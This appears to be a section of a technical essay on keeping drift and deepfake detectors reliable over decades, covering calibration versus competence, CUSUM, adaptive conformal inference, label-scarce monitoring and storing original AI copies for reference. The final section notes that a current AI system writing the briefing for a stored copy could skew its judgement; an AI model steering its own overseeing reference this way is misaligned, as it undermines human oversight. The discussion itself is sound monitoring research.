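A test of deepfake detectors suggests that age may affect calibration only through how well a detector can still tell real images from fake ones. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) used fake faces from 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. The detectors are classifiers that estimate the probability that an image is fake, not novelty detectors. Calibration error is the average gap between that probability and the actual frequency of fakes, and competence is the detector's AUROC on one generator's images.

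Biswas fitted a calibrator, which converts raw scores into probabilities, on six face-swapping generators and then froze it. For comparison, he also fitted a new calibrator for each generator using labelled images. These are four of the results for Xception, the main network:

| Generator | Released | Competence | Error, frozen calibrator | Error, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blendface | 2023 | 0.943 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
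| ddim | 2020 | 0.766 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | 2022 | 0.521 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| pixart | 2023 | 0.433 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The frozen calibrator's error fell as competence rose, with a correlation of −0.98. The correlation between release year and the raw scores' error was 0.30, but it dropped to 0.01 when Biswas held competence fixed. He concludes that time has no independent effect.

The evidence for that is weaker for the frozen calibrator, whose error still had a correlation of 0.36 with release year at fixed competence. This correlation isn't statistically significant, but with only 21 generators the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. Competence already accounts for about 96% of the variation in this error, though, so any separate effect of time would be small in practice.

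Biswas also reports that the frozen calibrator's error stayed below 0.08 for six face-swapping generators from 2016 to 2023. This is weak evidence about how long a calibrator lasts, because he had fitted it on other images from the same generators.

The study counts against the idea that a detector gets worse merely by being old, but time can still make it worse by lowering competence. Similarly, in the drifting-number model, elapsed time has no effect once the distance moved is fixed, but that distance grows every year.

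Recalibrating with about 100 labelled frames reduced the median error to 0.03–0.05, even for a detector with an AUROC of 0.26, because a calibrator can learn to reverse an inverted score. But it can't add information that the score lacks. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.5, the best it can do is assign every image the same probability of being fake, equal to the overall share of fakes.

Biswas tried to track competence without labels by measuring how far a batch's scores lay from a frozen reference. The correlation between this distance and competence was 0.96 for Xception, −0.34 for EfficientNet and −0.94 for a transformer based on CLIP, though the CLIP comparison used a different reference set. Engineers who replaced the network every few years but kept the old monitor could therefore trust the wrong batches. On EfficientNet, using the distance to choose which batches to defer gave an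 average error of 53%, compared with 47% when the network answered everything. The entropy of the predictions correlated negatively with competence on all three networks, although the correlation on EfficientNet was only −0.38.

### Reasons to expect compounding, and reasons not to

Errors can compound when a model learns from its own labels or a detector stores its own decisions. They could also compound through the people who review alarms, even if nobody updated the detector. Suppose 1,000 familiar inputs arrive each day and the staff can examine 50 alarms. At first they can examine every alarm. After 20 years, the frozen detector in the first table raises about 520 false alarms a day, so the staff examine about one alarm in ten, and after 40 years about one in twenty. Most real novelties would then go unexamined, even though the detector had flagged them. The staff would also find fewer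 new examples for retraining, which would leave the next model further behind. No experiment has tracked this loop over a period of years.

The opposite case rests partly on arithmetic, since feedback below the critical strength settles, as the self-updated detector does at 20% with yearly updates. Some measured errors have also levelled off, including LightGBM's miss rate on the API Graph collection of Android apps. Resets can remove accumulated error as long as the original model remains a good starting point, and labels can repair calibration. But errors also level off when a detector flags everything, so levelling off alone isn't reassuring.

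How repairable these failures are therefore depends on whether an operator notices them in time and has something trustworthy to correct them with.

### Adding up small deviations

Cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, looks for changes too small to stand out in a single measurement. It keeps a running total:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k)

Here e_t is the latest measurement, ν is its normal mean, and k is the size of deviation to ignore. The detector raises an alarm when the running total g_t passes a threshold. In the drifting-number model with k = 0.5, the total keeps falling back towards zero for the first five years and then climbs faster and faster. If ν followed the data from year to year, the average deviation would stay at 0.1 and the slow drift would never build up in the total.

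*OOD-RL-Bench* includes a simulated spacecraft landing in which the forces on the craft change gradually over 200 steps. A detector that predicts the craft's next state with an ensemble of networks had the highest AUROC on this test, 0.869, even though the test seems ideal for CUSUM. CUSUM's average AUROC over all nine kinds of fault was 0.495, about the same as guessing.

Even the best-ranking detector raised its alarm very late, on average 326 steps after the drift began in a run that had only 334 steps left. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and under slow drift the scores took a long time to exceed it. A detector that summarised recent stretches of data ranked less well (0.799) but raised its alarm after 81 steps. These results show that a detector can rank drifting inputs well and still warn too late, but they come from one simulator and don't rule out CUSUM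 for other systems.

CUSUM also assumes that ν is still the right baseline. After decades of harmless change, it would correctly signal that the mean had moved, and the operator would have to choose a new baseline.

### Correcting the threshold after every answer

Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for prediction sets, which list the plausible answers for an input. If the sets should omit the true answer a share α of the time, the method adjusts a working level α_t after each step:

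α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

err_t is 1 if the set omitted the true answer and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an omission lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. If α_t falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the next step must be a success and α_t rises again. Similarly, α_t can't go far above 1. Because α_t stays within these limits, omissions can't run ahead of or behind their target for long. After T steps, the actual error rate differs from α by at most

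(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

With these settings and α_1 = 0.1, the limit is 181/T. Over 40 years, one true answer a day would guarantee an error rate within 1.2 percentage points of the target, but one a week would guarantee only that it is within 8.7 points, a margin almost as large as the target.

To control a novelty detector this way, an operator would count an error each time the detector flagged a familiar input. Someone would have to establish which inputs were familiar, and the guarantee would cover false alarms but not misses. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole stream, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the guarantee for exchangeable data. A detector could meet a 5% target by flagging every twentieth input, regardless of content.

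Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. A fixed level failed badly for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target. But Gibbs and Candès could get the true answer from the market the next day with no extra work, and few novelty detectors get answers that promptly. They also kept refitting the forecasting model to the last 1,250 trading days.

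### Monitoring with few labels or none

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that labels for recent predictions are often late or incomplete. One solution is to label only a sample. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every input that the detector flags and a small random share of those it accepts. The random share is needed to discover a rising miss rate.

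The random checks can be very slow to reveal a change in the miss rate when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive each day, one of them is novel, and the detector misses a tenth of the novel ones. If people check 1% of accepted inputs, they will find a missed novel input about once every 1,000 days. They could need decades to notice that the miss rate had doubled.

*ASAT* (2025) uses human labels to adjust the detector's score as well as its threshold. Its guarantee assumes correct labels and conditions that don't change. The paper suggests handling changing conditions by detecting each shift and starting again, which suits sudden jumps better than steady drift. It leaves the full analysis of changing conditions to future work, along with noisy labels and covariate shift.

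When true labels are scarce, automatic labels can supplement them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's error from automatic labels and uses true labels to correct the estimate. Suppose the error measured with automatic labels is 4% on 10,000 inputs. On another 100 inputs, it is 5% with automatic labels but 12% with true ones. The corrected estimate is 4% plus the seven-point difference, or 11%.

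This method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however the data change and however bad the automatic labels are. It assumes every round includes some true labels for a representative sample of inputs. It doesn't guarantee a quick alarm, partly because it monitors the average error since the start. If a model worked well for 30 years and its error then jumped by ten percentage points, that average would take another 30 years to rise by five points. An operator would have to restart the monitor regularly.

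Other monitors use no labels after deployment. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that draws many random versions of a network's last layer and finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with batches of familiar inputs. The method is meant to ignore harmless shifts, which a frozen distance monitor would flag.

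Their proof requires assumptions about the shift and about how the correct labels relate to the inputs. Some such assumption is unavoidable because harmless drift and real novelty can produce identical unlabelled data, as Balachandran proved. The versions also share every earlier layer, so information that those layers have discarded can't cause them to disagree.

Even fresh labels may restore reliability only by making a system answer less often. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when an answer is likely to be right. When the correct answers changed but the inputs looked the same, recalibrating with fresh labels restored reliability at 5% severity only by roughly halving the share of inputs the system answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, which means many users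 would already have received wrong answers.

### Who could still supply trustworthy labels

The most durable labels come from events, such as whether a patient survives or a forecast storm arrives, because these don't depend on what anyone believed 40 years earlier. Such labels can take months or years to become available, and they show whether an answer was wrong more often than whether an input was novel. They can also be missing for the cases that matter most, because if the system hands an input to a person who acts differently, nobody learns what the system's own action would have caused.

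Human experts can judge novelty directly, but their standards change. After 40 years, few of the people who defined the known classes will still be working, and their successors may find things ordinary that the original experts would have flagged. Engineers could measure this change by archiving old inputs with their original labels and asking each new generation of experts to label them again. If the new labels differed, someone would still have to decide whether the standard had drifted or improved.

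The base-rate problem affects experts too. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel and experts mislabel 2% of everything they see, only about 5% of the inputs they call novel will be novel. A second opinion helps only if the two experts make different mistakes.

Newer AI models could label far more inputs than people could. They may have been trained on much more data from recent decades than the system they are checking, but if they were also trained on its outputs or on the same flawed data, they may repeat its errors. The antivirus engines that supply labels for Android malware have a similar weakness, because they label any new kind of malware they miss as benign. An operator would need some labels from observed events or careful human investigation to check the automated labellers.

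### Consulting an original copy

Another proposal is to store copies of the original system for later reference. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss how institutions run by advanced AI could keep their goals stable for very long periods. Digital error correction could keep the stored copies intact, and later systems could consult one when it was unclear whether they still followed the original goals.

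This would prevent one kind of compounding, because a copy that nobody updates isn't trained on later versions' mistakes. It would also help separate changes in the system from changes in the world. Engineers could run the original and current systems on the same archived inputs, and any difference in their answers would come from the systems. They would still need labels to tell which answer was better.

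But an original copy is also a frozen reference, so storing it perfectly preserves its judgement about old situations without extending it to new ones. In the drifting-number model, it would flag 98% of familiar inputs after 40 years. If it used a detector that fails silently, it might instead answer confidently about conditions it had never encountered.

People could explain the new world to an advanced system before asking it a question, which they could not do with a simple detector. A capable copy of the system might then give a better answer than any fixed threshold could. But if the current system wrote the explanation, its errors could influence the answer. Independent records and rival explanations would reduce that risk. Engineers could also start a fresh copy for each question, so that a misleading explanation would not affect later answers.

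In the same model, if the operator stored a new copy every ten years, the latest one would never be more than one standard deviation out of date. Comparing several copies could also show when their answers began to differ. But the later copies might already contain errors, so the operator would again need labels to decide which one to trust.

Someone also has to decide when to consult the copy. If the current system consults it only when its own detector raises an alarm, it will never do so if that detector fails silently. Consulting the copy on a random sample of decisions would avoid this, but most of the effort would go into explaining ordinary cases.
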